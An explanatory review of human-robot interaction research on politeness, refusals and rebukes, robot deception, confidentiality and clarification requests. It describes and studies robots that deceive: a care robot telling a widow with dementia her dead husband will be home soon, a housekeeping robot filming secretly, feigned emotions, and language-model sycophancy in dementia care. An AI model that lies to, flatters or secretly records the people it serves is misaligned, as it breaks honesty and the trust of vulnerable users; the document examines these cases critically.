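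Benotti and Blackburn mainly discuss how a robot could understand such remarks. They address whether it should be polite itself only in some closing thoughts, chiefly that a machine able to handle politeness would have to reason about people's intentions, beliefs and desires. But their counts suggest that a robot needs to understand politeness whether or not it uses any, because one that recognised only plain orders could miss more than half of what people like these players asked it to do.

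### Do people want a polite robot?

Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in *Should robots be polite?*, interviewed 17 German speakers, mostly students. They asked them about politeness between people, then unveiled Furhat, a talking robot head, and asked what they expected of it. The interviewees recognised two kinds of politeness in people. Rule-governed politeness consists of learned formulas, such as "thank you" and the formal German *Sie*. Adaptive politeness means responding to the individual, for example by listening attentively or giving an indirect answer to spare someone's feelings.

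The interviewees mostly expected robots to show only the rule-governed kind of politeness, at a constant level and without losing any information. One reasoned that people are sometimes annoyed or hungry, whereas a robot would always be equally polite. Others doubted that a robot could be polite at all and said any credit belonged to its programmers.

At home, however, nine interviewees expected to personalise a robot, and one didn't want to live with something incredibly polite. Lumer and Buschmeier therefore recommend formulas suited to the local culture in public places, with adaptive politeness as an option at home. This is sensible advice for a museum, where the robot meets strangers. It is less certain what someone like Abe would want, since the interviewees' average age was 29. Expectations may also change quickly. Fifteen interviewees later talked briefly with the robot, and five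 of the 11 who then gave a clear answer said their views had changed.

People who encounter polite robots in experiments have mostly responded well to them. A review in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) reports that people find polite robots friendlier and less intrusive, and are more willing to let them pass in a crowd. Politeness is less reliable at getting people to do things. In one study, direct speech with polite gestures generally made patients more likely to follow health advice. But politeness gave robots no advantage when they encouraged people through tiring or boring tasks.

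Kaptelinin and colleagues also tested how people judge a robot that answers rudeness with rudeness. Each of 24 students in Sweden played a fellow customer while an experimenter, also acting as a customer, ordered from a robot waiter. The experimenter and the robot could each be polite or rude. In one version, the robot asked the complaining experimenter whether he was blind. The students generally disliked the rude robot, but they commonly found its behaviour fairer and more justifiable if the experimenter had been rude first.

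Designers should be cautious about using this licence. The students were watching someone else receive the insult, and a resident who snaps at a care robot may be in pain. In an earlier focus group that Kaptelinin and colleagues mention, older people and their carers were divided even over a robot that refused a rudely worded request.

### Refusing a request

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) sorts the grounds for refusing a command into three kinds. It calls a refusal objective if there is evidence that the machine must not comply, normative if complying would breach a legal or ethical norm, and practical if complying would needlessly disrupt the machine's work. If the person tries to override the refusal, the machine reconsiders the command.

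When the problem is safety, people seem to like a refusal that comes with an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had people rate a robot's replies in short written scenes. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. An empathic refusal expressed worry that someone might get hurt, and a constructive one offered to fetch a trolley. People rated constructive refusals as the most trustworthy and empathic refusals as the most empathic. A constructive refusal also protects the supervisor's negative face, because it leaves a way to get the crate moved. Robin could use one for Abe's pizza by suggesting another dish. A constructive refusal would work less well if somebody asked the robot to help with a theft, since there may be no acceptable version of the request.

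A robot sometimes has more than one reason to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) imagine a woman who tells a robot to bring her a colleague's backpack so that she can try to guess the password to his laptop. Helping her would be wrong, and the robot's arms are too weak to carry the bag. If the robot mentions only its arms, it implies that it would have helped if it were stronger, but giving only the moral reason implies that it can carry backpacks. Giving both reasons takes longer, and the remark about its arms may make the moral reason sound less serious.

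Hanson and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos in which an actor told a small robot, Nao, to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping colleague. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine requests and, after each, chose the best of four refusals.

| Reason given in the refusal | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
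| The act would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| None | 20 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |

The choices hardly varied with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the task. A robot should therefore give the moral reason whenever there is one, but participants were evenly split on whether it should add the practical one. Those in favor thought the practical reason would teach people what the robot can do or discourage them from asking again. Others thought a robot's poor aim was irrelevant to whether it should throw coffee at someone.

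The participants already knew what the robot could do, so they had little to learn from the practical reason. They were also in no hurry, and they thought even the request with the empty cup was fairly wrong. Outside the laboratory, a robot could reasonably give the moral reason first and add the practical one only if the person might otherwise rely on an ability the robot lacks.

Even when a robot gives only one reason for refusing, it can say too much or too little. *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) describes a robot that refused to steal a cash box by explaining twice, once for a green box and once for a red one, that stealing was forbidden. Jackson suggests that the robot say just once that it cannot steal because stealing is forbidden. But a short, general refusal can mislead if the norm depends on the place. A robot that refuses to shout in a library should mention the library,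 or people may conclude that it never raises its voice, even to warn someone outdoors.

### Matching the rebuke to the wrong

When a robot refuses a request on moral grounds, it also criticises the person who asked. Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams therefore proposed that a refusal should threaten that person's face, or public self-image, in proportion to how wrong the request is. They tested this in 2019 with 58 people recruited online, in an experiment that Jackson's thesis also includes. Their videos show the humanoid robot Pepper teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

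Pepper replied with a question or a rebuke. In the wallet case, the question was, "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" The rebuke was, "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw all four combinations and rated each reply from 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too harsh), with 50 as ideal.

The results favoured matching, but unevenly. Jackson reports them as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Researchers commonly treat values below 3 as inconclusive. The rebuke for requesting a hint was far too harsh (nearly 89,000), and it was the only reply that clearly made people like the robot less (96). There was weak evidence that the question about the wallet was too mild (2.7), but it did not make people like the robot less. The evidence that the two matched replies were about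 right was also weak (1.4 and 2.96).

The experiment therefore gives good reason not to scold people for small wrongs, but much weaker reason to scold them for serious ones. Jackson similarly concludes that a robot in doubt should choose the gentler reply. However, the experiment used only two requests, and neither reply contained a plain "no".

In a follow-up on gender, Jackson, Williams and Nicole Smith found signs that people view a refusal more favourably if the robot seems male, and if the person it refuses is a man. If designers tuned refusals to please as many people as possible, robots with female voices might end up deferring more than those with male voices. A high approval rating is therefore not enough to show that a reply is good.

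Mott and colleagues compared all four of Brown and Levinson's strategies face to face. Thirty-one people from a university, averaging about 24 years old, each played Riley, a worker building a circuit with a colleague, Sam, and a Furhat robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to hand over Sam's code for collecting payment, to falsify their time on the task, to agree that Sam is unqualified, or to play a harmless prank on Sam. Each participant made all four requests and heard all four replies to each.

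The blunt reply called the request "absolutely wrong". The positively polite one began "Hey friend" and asked whether Riley was trying to get them into trouble. The negatively polite one apologised and said that "on this team, we don't ask such things". The off-record one was, "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." The average ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Reply | Harshness | Fit with the wrong (4 = about right, lower = too polite) | Likely effectiveness | Appropriateness |
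|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 4.95 | 4.02 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Positively polite | 3.27 | 3.30 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Negatively polite | 2.19 | 2.77 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Off-record | 2.93 | 2.89 | 3.65 | 4.62 |

The blunt reply was most in proportion to the wrongs, but people found the formal apology more appropriate, though they thought it too polite for what Riley had asked. Apparently a reply can be in proportion and still seem out of place coming from a robot. The familiar reply and the hint did worse on both effectiveness and appropriateness. Mott and colleagues suggest that people may find it insincere when a robot claims a closeness it doesn't have, or may not think it has the standing to tease them.

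They recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot uses only the two direct styles. It is blunt about wrongs with material consequences, such as cheating, and formal about social offences, such as mocking Sam. But the case for ever being blunt is not strong. The formal reply had the highest average for appropriateness with all four requests, including the one for Sam's payment code. The blunt reply's advantage was mainly that people expected it to be more effective, scoring 5.84 against 5.03 in the cheating case, for example. A robot that always used the formal reply would be a little less effective and seldom offend anyone.

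The experiment used only one wording for each of the four strategies, so it tested the wordings as much as the strategies. Mott and colleagues themselves call the "Hey friend" reply passive-aggressive, as many people would, and a warmer version might have done better. Nobody in the experiment was really cheating anyone, and a person who had just tried to take a colleague's pay might react quite differently to a robot's apology.

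### A formula for proportion

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, tried to write the idea of proportion down as a formula that a robot could use. They call their own model naive, and offer it mostly to show what such a formula would have to include. The value of a reply, U, is its moral value M plus its social value S. In slightly simplified notation:

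U = M + S

M = Σ ( |a − b| − |a − c| − β|a − c| )

S = −Σ ( I × F )

The sums cover everyone present, including the offender. The actual severity of the wrong is a, the severity a given person believed it had is b, and the severity the reply conveys is c. M is therefore high if the reply corrects people's mistaken beliefs. β is an extra penalty for conveying the wrong severity, which Wen and Williams treat as a form of dishonesty. I is how much the offender cares about their image in front of a given person, and F is how much the reply threatens their face.

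Suppose a boy laughs at a girl's reading in front of a robot tutor and one other child. On an invented scale, the wrong has a severity of 6. The boy thinks it is 2, and the other two children think it is 5. A mild remark, "Let's listen to her," conveys a severity of 4 and has a face threat of 1. A firm rebuke, "That was unkind," conveys 6 and has a face threat of 3. Without the extra penalty, M is 0 for the mild remark and 6 for the rebuke. The totals then depend on the boy and on β:

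| Case | Mild remark | Firm rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| The boy cares little about his image (I = 0.5 for each person), β = 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| The boy cares a lot (I = 1.5), β = 0 | −4.5 | −7.5 |
| The boy cares a lot (I = 1.5), β = 1 | −10.5 | −7.5 |

The rebuke is the better choice if the boy doesn't much mind what the others think, and the mild remark is better if he does. Raising β makes the rebuke better even for the sensitive boy. Wen and Williams suggest that β might be higher for a teacher than for a tour guide, so on these numbers a robot tutor should rebuke a sensitive boy, while a robot guide should make the mild remark. This is plausible, because children rely on a teacher to tell them how serious something is.

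The children's prior beliefs add the same amount to every reply's score, so they don't affect which reply scores highest. They would matter only if the robot compared speaking with staying silent, but the model has no score for silence. If silence scored 0, the robot should say nothing in the last two cases, even though the girl might take its silence as approval of the laughter.

Wen and Williams give several other reasons why the model is too simple. It treats everyone present alike, though correcting the offender may matter more than correcting a bystander. A victim may welcome the support, or may resent a robot that speaks for her and makes her look helpless. Embarrassment also doesn't grow steadily with audience size, since ten more witnesses matter much more to someone who had two than to someone who had 102.

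A threat to face can also have benefits. Hearing the rebuke may make the victim feel better, and the offender may remember a harsh one longer. But if a designer gave these benefits too much weight, the robot might start looking for opportunities to shame people in public.

Researchers disagree about how actively a robot should object to wrongs. Wen, Kim and colleagues hold that a robot that can talk should not only follow moral norms itself but also actively encourage people to comply with them. Wen and Williams share the aim of strengthening good norms but worry about "norm policing", in which robots become instruments of surveillance. A robot has reason to object when someone asks it to do wrong, because the request involves it. If it also commented on whatever it overheard in a day room, people would soon become guarded around it.

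### Appealing to a role instead of a rule

Most of the rebukes in these experiments appeal to a rule, such as that it is wrong to look in someone's wallet. This suits deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties and rules. Confucian ethics instead gives a central place to relationships and to how well people live up to their roles as parent, child, teacher or friend. Wen, Jackson and colleagues proposed that robots could base their moral language on such roles. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams (2022) argue for combining the two approaches.

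Hanson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two refusals. A rule-based robot says it can't obey because that would violate a norm, while a role-based robot says it wouldn't be a good teammate if it obeyed. The researchers report that people's preference between the two depended on the context. The formal reply in Mott's experiment had elements of both, mentioning a duty and what "we" do "on this team". The appeal to the team may partly explain the reply's success, but it also included an apology, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

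The Confucian approach also sees value in embarrassment. Wen and Williams explain that a rebuke can help an offender develop a "heart of shame", an important part of moral self-cultivation. On this view, a robot that always spared people embarrassment would deprive them of a chance to improve. A teacher may be entitled to use shame this way with a pupil she knows well, but a museum robot has a much weaker claim to do so with a visitor it has just met. A robot that works for an old man should probably not try to improve his character at all.

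It also matters whose role the robot mentions. "A good son wouldn't ask that" attacks the whole person and is likely to hurt more than citing a rule would. "I wouldn't be a good helper if I did that" makes the same objection without judging the other person's character. If Bob asks Robin to open letters addressed to his father, Abe, Robin could refuse, explain that reading Abe's post would make it a poor helper to him, and offer to ask Abe whether he would like Bob's help with it.

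However, roles have weaknesses as a basis for refusal. Some traditional roles are unfair, and a robot that told a woman what a good daughter does could help keep her at home. Strangers may have no shared role to appeal to, so a robot guide that sees one visitor take another's bag should rely on the rule against theft. A robot's own roles can also conflict. Robin is Bob's assistant as well as Abe's helper, and a good assistant to Bob might well open the letters. To see why it should refuse, Robin needs a norm that applies in every role, such as that people's letters are private.

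## When may a robot deceive, and what may it tell others?

A robot that keeps Abe's letters private may still have to choose between privacy and honesty. If Bob asks Robin whether a letter has come from the hospital, Robin could tell him, refuse to say, or claim that there was no post. Telling him would break a confidence, and the claim would be a lie. Refusing is honest, but Bob may then guess that the letter came.

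### Three kinds of deception

According to the philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a sentence or a glance, in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and when this serves some further purpose. The purpose often belongs to the people who designed the robot. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

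- **External state deception** is about the world outside the robot. A museum guide tells visitors that the whale room is closed, only to keep the tour on time.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks. A peer robot tells a child that it is nervous about the spelling test too.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity that the robot has. A care robot turns its head away while a resident undresses, but a camera in its chest keeps recording.

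Danaher thinks that robots' lies about the outside world raise no special problem. If it would be wrong for a human guide to lie about the whale room, it would also be wrong for a robot guide.

More controversially, Danaher argues that the feelings a robot displays are usually not deceptive. People cannot look into one another's minds, so they judge feelings by behaviour, and he thinks they should judge robots the same way. On this view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, a robot that seems to care about a resident misleads her only if the rest of its behaviour doesn't fit, for instance if it often acts against her interests.

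But people can have evidence about a robot that they never have about a friend. A programmer might open the software and find that it plays "I missed you" whenever nobody has spoken for six hours. Danaher could reply that a friend's affection also has a mechanism behind it, but the robot's mechanism is so simple that it is evidence against the feeling being real, and the resident can't see it.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind, and often a form of betrayal. He borrows from the philosopher Avishai Margalit a distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. A companion robot can enter a thick relation with someone whose daily life it shares, so secretly recording her for a company is worse than a breach of contract. Danaher admits that this argument works only if the friendship is real. But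 the company would have wronged her either way, because it invited her to trust the robot and then exploited that trust.

### What the public thinks

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether ordinary people also distinguish the three kinds. Their 498 online participants, aged 18 to 84, each read one of three stories:

- Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her robot medical assistant when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot says he will be home soon.
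- Alex rents a holiday house in an area with recent robberies. A robot housekeeper seems able only to clean, but it secretly films as it works, even when Alex is there.
- A robot works in a home goods shop, where researchers are studying how the staff get on with it. While it carries a couch with Anita, it says that it will be sore tomorrow and that they aren't paid enough. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

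| Response | Lie to Maria | Hidden filming | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Offered one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said it was not justifiable | 6% | 36% | 23% |

People found the lie and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the soreness. In every group, about a fifth were unsure whether the robot's behavior was deceptive. The researchers had expected more people to be unsure about the soreness, since philosophers disagree about such cases.

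Participants also said how they would justify what the robot did. For the lie, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing Maria's feelings. For the filming, 23 mentioned robberies or safety and 15 mentioned checking the robot's work. For the soreness, 44 said that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues, and one mentioned the research. Because participants were asked for a justification, their answers show what they could think of, and some may not have found it convincing.

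About four in five of the people who read about the filming said that someone besides the robot was deceiving Alex, usually the owner of the house. In the other two groups, most people named nobody else, even though somebody must have programmed the robot to lie or complain. A company could take advantage of this, since people may blame the robot for a kind lie and overlook whoever programmed it.

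Rosero and colleagues used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differed in other ways. The lie was meant to benefit Maria, the filming apparently served the owner, and the pretended soreness left another worker carrying the couch. If the robot had lied to Maria to sell her something, approval would surely have been lower. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people care whom a deception serves than that they rank Danaher's three kinds. Opinions about the Maria story also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points. When participants were asked which behaviour they had been judging, only 60% to 72% of each group clearly named the intended one.

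### Displayed emotion

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), Sharkey and Sharkey hold, unlike Danaher, that a robot deceives anyone who comes to believe that it has feelings or cares about them, even if nobody intended this. They point out that some people with dementia mistake a toy doll for a real baby and give up their own bed for it, though its makers only meant to sell a toy. Other philosophers, such as Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, count something as deception only if someone meant to create the false belief.

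Sharkey and Sharkey judge such illusions by their effects on individuals and society, and accept that robot pets such as Paro can do people good. They worry most about young children and about older people with cognitive impairments. A child might come to prefer a companion that always agrees and puts up with selfish behaviour. An older person might neglect friends for the robot or become anxious about it. Relatives might visit less because they think the robot meets the person's need for company. People may also trust a caring robot with decisions it cannot make. It might not be able to tell a child using scissors for a craft project from one poking them into a toaster.

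These dangers are plausible, but Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that they are partly speculating, because it would be unethical to leave babies with robots to find out. Their indirect evidence comes from Romanian orphanages and from monkeys raised with artificial mothers. Both cases involve severe deprivation, which is very different from a weekly lesson with a robot tutor. In ordinary use, a smaller harm seems more likely, such as worry about a relationship that exists only on the person's side. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robots that coach older adults, mentions that some users may fear their robot will forget them while they are away from home.

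Removing all emotion from robots could also do harm. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* cites evidence that assistive technologies for older people may work better if they respond emotionally. A sensible compromise is for the robot to respond to the person's feelings without claiming any of its own. To a woman who has lost her husband, it can say, "That sounds very hard." It can probably also say, "I'm sorry for your loss," because people treat this as a customary condolence rather than a claim to feel sad. "I know how you feel" would be false, and "I'm lonely when you go out" would be worse because it might keep her at home.

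### An honest voice

A robot's voice and looks can mislead people before it has said anything about itself. Huang and Moore (2022) argue in *Is honesty the best policy for mismatched partners?* that a human-like robot seems to have roughly the knowledge, memory and conversational skill of a person. When it turns out not to, people don't know how to adjust or when to give up. They want a robot's appearance, voice and behaviour to be "honest signals" of what it can do. Their example is MiRo, an animal-like robot whose designers matched its voice to its body and behaviour. This is an opinion paper, and its claim that honest signals would improve conversations is a hypothesis.

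Pezzica (2022) makes a similar argument about design in *On Talkwithability*. A robot that looks as if people can talk with it, but can't hold a conversation, is misleading in the same way as a wall painted to look like a tunnel. Designers can fix this by making the robot more capable or by making it look less capable, for instance by leaving out its mouth. Pezzica thought robots were far from being able to converse as people do. Language models have since brought them closer, but a fluent voice can still mislead people in other ways. For example, a resident may assume that a robot that follows her story well today will remember it tomorrow.

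Older people and carers seem to share some of this concern. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* reports interviews in which participants discussed giving the humanoid robot Pepper a loved one's voice. One older person objected, "That would deceive me, I don’t want that." Professional carers feared the voice could distress residents and make them distrust the staff. Family carers also disliked the idea, and participants said the robot should be itself, including its funny way of speaking.

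### White lies

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell defend some deception in a 2017 chapter, *White Lies on Silver Tongues*. They start from standing norms, the ordinary expectations of a conversation, such as being truthful or polite. In Danaher's summary, a speaker deceives by violating a standing norm for an ulterior motive, and this is acceptable if the motive serves a greater good. A speaker can deceive without saying anything false, for instance by distracting someone with an irrelevant truth, which Isaac and Bridewell call paltering.

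In an interview with the technology site Gizmodo, Isaac gave the example of complimenting a colleague on a haircut. The compliment shows that the two belong to the same group and care about each other, whether or not the speaker likes the haircut. Isaac argued that people would find it easier to work with robots that could give such compliments. He also imagined a murderer who demands to know where his intended victim is. A robot that can lie might send him the wrong way, whereas one that cannot lie can only stay silent.

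The murderer example is a good reason to give robots the ability to lie, but not to let them lie every day. Bridewell told Gizmodo that a robot needs to represent other people's beliefs and goals, both to deceive and to recognise deception. It would need much the same ability to avoid misleading people by accident, for instance by mentioning a bench in a room that is closed.

White lies also do more harm when robots tell them than when people do, and a robot can usually be kind without lying. If residents learn that a care robot says whatever is kind, they will have less reason to believe it when it tells them that their test results are fine. Because thousands of robots may run the same software, one well-known lie could damage trust in all of them. Flattery may not even please people. Huang and Moore cite a study in which people reacted badly to a robot's deceptive praise.

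### When a widow asks for her husband

Maria's question is a real and common problem for carers. The British charity Alzheimer's Society, in *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?*, describes a range of responses from the whole truth to a lie. A robot might put them to Maria, whose husband was called Steven, as follows:

| Response | What the robot could say |
|---|---|
| Tell the whole truth | "Steven died three years ago." |
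| Look for another meaning | "Is there something you wanted to talk to him about?" |
| Distract | "You're missing him. Shall we put on some of your music?" |
| Go along with the belief | "What would he like for supper?" |
| Lie | "He'll be home soon." |

Alzheimer's Society advises starting from the truth, but not repeatedly breaking the news of a death to someone who hears it as new each time. A person who asks for a dead relative may want comfort or a chance to reminisce. She may also still be grieving, and then it might be best to acknowledge the death gently and talk about their life together. The charity would keep direct lies for when anything else would cause significant harm, and compares them to antipsychotic drugs, which carers should use only under very select conditions and with extreme care. Guidance on care robots from Santa Clara University likewise treats deception as a last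 resort, after avoiding the question or changing the subject.

Carers sometimes lie to people with dementia, and *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) discusses what would happen if robots did the same. In early dementia, carers often remind people of the date, where they are and who their relatives are. Later, these reminders can cause distress, and carers may instead tell "therapeutic lies", which are meant to benefit the person and not the carer. A robot would have to judge which approach suits each resident, and whether that has changed. A therapeutic lie can also stop working after repeated use, so the robot would need new ones, and it is unclear whether people would accept a robot that was free to invent them.

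Cox and colleagues add that carers sometimes deceive residents because they are short of time or staff. This reason applies less to a robot, which can listen to Maria talk about Steven all afternoon. In the deception experiment's story, the robot had to answer Maria and couldn't call her doctor every time. But the story didn't mention asking her about Steven or turning to another activity. The participants' approval therefore suggests that they preferred a lie to a painful truth, but not that they preferred it to these gentler replies.

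The lie can also cause trouble later in the evening, if Maria refuses to eat or go to bed until Steven comes home. A robot that runs on a language model may start giving such replies even if nobody decided that it should, because these models tend to agree with their users. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) examines this tendency, called sycophancy, in dementia care. It would be safer for the robot to begin by asking about Steven, and for those who know Maria well to decide in advance whether it may ever do more than ask.

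Most evidence from care homes is about robot animals, which mislead people less directly than a spoken lie does. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care staff and managers were more concerned about residents' wellbeing than about deception, and some went along with residents who took the robots for real animals. Cox and colleagues describe a study of nursing homes in which people worried about deception at first but mostly became comfortable with robot pets after seeing them in use.

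Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, observed that some residents treated robot animals as living beings, some as objects and some as something in between. According to an editorial, *Sociology of emotion and affect*, ethical guidelines required staff in the five Swedish homes to introduce the animals as robots. Instead, staff watched residents' emotions and let them decide what the animals were. Many residents played along happily, as children do with dolls, but some became angry because they felt manipulated into playing with a fake. Staff approval therefore cannot substitute for residents' approval. Yet *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of the research, found that judgments about acceptable deception in dementia care come mostly from carers and researchers, and seldom directly from people with dementia.

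### What a robot may tell others

A robot can also wrong someone by telling the truth to the wrong person. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she introduced in 2004, helps to explain when this happens. On her view, privacy does not require people to keep information secret. It requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. To check whether a flow is appropriate, one asks five questions:

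1. Whom is the information about?
2. Who passes it on?
3. Who receives it?
4. What kind of information is it?
5. On what terms does it flow, for example in confidence, with permission or because the law requires it?

A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects the doctor to tell the specialist treating her liver. It would be a serious breach for the doctor to tell her employer, even though only the recipient is different.

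The theory gives different answers for a companion robot and a robot tutor:

| Question | Companion robot | Robot tutor |
|---|---|---|
| What does it hear? | Abe has a daughter whom Bob has never heard of | A girl didn't do her homework because her father was throwing plates |
| What is the norm of the setting? | A confidant keeps family secrets | A teacher discreetly passes on signs of danger |
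| Who may be told? | Nobody, unless Abe agrees | The member of staff responsible for protecting children |
| Who should not be told? | Bob, or the robot's manufacturer | Her classmates, other parents or, at first, her father |

If Abe instead told Robin that he had fallen in the night, the norms of both health care and friendship would apply. Robin should ask whether it may tell the nurse. If Abe is only bruised and says no, Robin should probably respect that. If he has hit his head and seems confused, Robin should call for help and tell him that it is doing so. Permission to tell the nurse does not extend to telling Abe's son, Bob.

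Abe may also not know who else is listening. Unlike a friend, a companion robot may well keep a transcript on a company's server. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that children and older people may confide in a robot they think of as a friend without realising that it could share what they say. If Robin said "I won't tell anyone" while employees of its manufacturer could read the conversation, it would be breaking a confidence and hiding its capacity to share what it hears. People may also be writing the robot's replies, as in the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo. The participants there seem to have known this, but someone who didn't would be confiding in strangers without realising it.

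Danaher argues that a companion robot owes loyalty to the person who lives with it, and that its manufacturer is outside that relationship. He also mentions an alternative that doesn't depend on friendship, which is to treat the robot or its makers like a lawyer or trustee, who must act in the client's interest. This seems the firmer basis for confidentiality, since Abe is entitled to confidentiality even if he thinks of Robin as an appliance.

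Formal consent is not always enough. Rosero and colleagues describe how test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner took pictures of people at home, including children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images to train software, and some of the images ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people had agreed to the recording. But a person who lets a vacuum cleaner take pictures can still reasonably expect that strangers won't share pictures of her in the bathroom. The participants' strong disapproval of the robot housekeeper is consistent with this expectation, although the experiment can't show whether they objected more to the filming or to its secrecy.

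The robot tutor should never promise a pupil secrecy, because keeping quiet could leave a child in danger. If the girl says, "Can I tell you something? You mustn't tell anyone," the robot can answer that it may have to tell a teacher if someone could get hurt. Some children will then say nothing, which is a real loss, but a broken promise might stop a child from confiding in anyone again.

A robot that often mishears children will find it hard to decide what counts as danger. It could mistake "Dad hit the table" for "Dad hit Mabel." The robot should pass on the girl's words, preferably with the recording, and let a trained person judge whether she is in danger. It should not question her further, since its questions might suggest answers to her. Most trouble at home is less serious. If she says that her parents are separating, her teacher might like to know why she is tired, but the robot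 can ask whether she wants to tell the teacher herself.

Contextual integrity works best where the norms are already clear, as they are for doctors and teachers. People have had little time to agree on what a companion robot may repeat to others. Abe may think of Robin as a friend, while Bob thinks of it as a monitor. Existing norms can also be bad. If staff in a care home gossip about residents, a robot that followed the local norms would gossip too.

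Asking permission solves part of the problem, but permission can go out of date. In *IDEA Lab Highlights Ethical Approaches to Using Social Robots in Long-Term Care*, the University of British Columbia reports that care homes commonly asked residents for verbal consent at the start but had few ways of checking it later, even for residents whose memory was getting worse. A woman who agreed in March that a robot could share her moods with her daughter may have forgotten by June. The robot could ask again each time it has something to pass on: "You said you slept badly. Shall I tell Anna?"

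## Can a robot change the norms of the people it talks to?

By asking a clarifying question, a robot can suggest that it is willing to do something it should refuse. Suppose a man tells a robot, "Break her phone," and the robot knows two women he might mean. If it asks whether to break Shauna's phone or Leah's, he will conclude that it is ready to break one of them. Jackson and Williams, who give this example in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, worry that such a reply misrepresents the robot and also makes breaking phones seem more acceptable to the people who hear it.

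### The clarification problem

Grice's maxims explain why the question misleads people. A cooperative speaker asks only for information that affects what happens next. A robot that would refuse either way has no reason to ask whose phone the man means, so he assumes his answer matters. If the robot then says it can't break Leah's phone, he may still think it would have broken Shauna's.

The mistake comes from the order in which the robot's software works. Dialogue systems usually work out what each phrase refers to before they check whether the request is acceptable, and if they find two possibilities, they immediately ask which one the person means. This is efficient for the kind of request designers had in mind, such as asking for a cup. But even a robot with a reliable moral check can still ask the question, because the check comes later.

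Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested the effect on 58 American adults, who watched videos of the robot Pepper in a laboratory. The first video showed that one of the computers was running an experiment. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Next, half of them saw someone tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

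On both questions, ratings rose about one standard deviation more among people who had seen the exchange about knocking over a computer. This is a large effect for a ten-second video, though with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. In an earlier experiment, participants read a similar dialogue and imagined that the robot was talking to them. Their answers shifted by a similar amount, so a robot may influence people who overhear it as much as the person it is talking to.

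The robot's question may not have caused the whole shift. The two groups also heard different requests, and a person who calmly tells a robot to knock over a computer may imply that the computer is broken or worthless. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request itself, or repeated exposure to the idea, could explain the result. Participants rated only what the robot might do, and may still have thought it wrong for a person to do the same. The researchers also didn't test a human who asked the same question, so the experiment can't show whether robots have more or less influence than people.

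### Checking before asking

Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe an algorithm that moves the moral check forward. They built it into DIARC, a software system for robots that could already ask for clarification and reject forbidden actions. When a request is ambiguous, the robot now does the following:

1. It lists the possible meanings of the request.
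2. It makes a temporary copy of what it knows about the world and simulates carrying out each meaning there.
3. It rejects a meaning if carrying it out would involve a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden state or be impossible, and it records the reason.
4. It counts the meanings that are left. If there are none, it explains why it can't do any of them. If there is one, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and does it. If there are several, it asks which the person meant, and mentions only those.

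In one demonstration, a simulated robot can see two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. It must not destroy anything or fetch the fragile vase.

| Request | Acceptable meanings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | 2 | Asks whether the person wants the green one or the red one |
| "Get the vase" | 1 | Says it will get the plastic one and can't get the fragile one, then gets it |
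| "Destroy the notebook" | 0 | Says it can't destroy either because destroying is forbidden |

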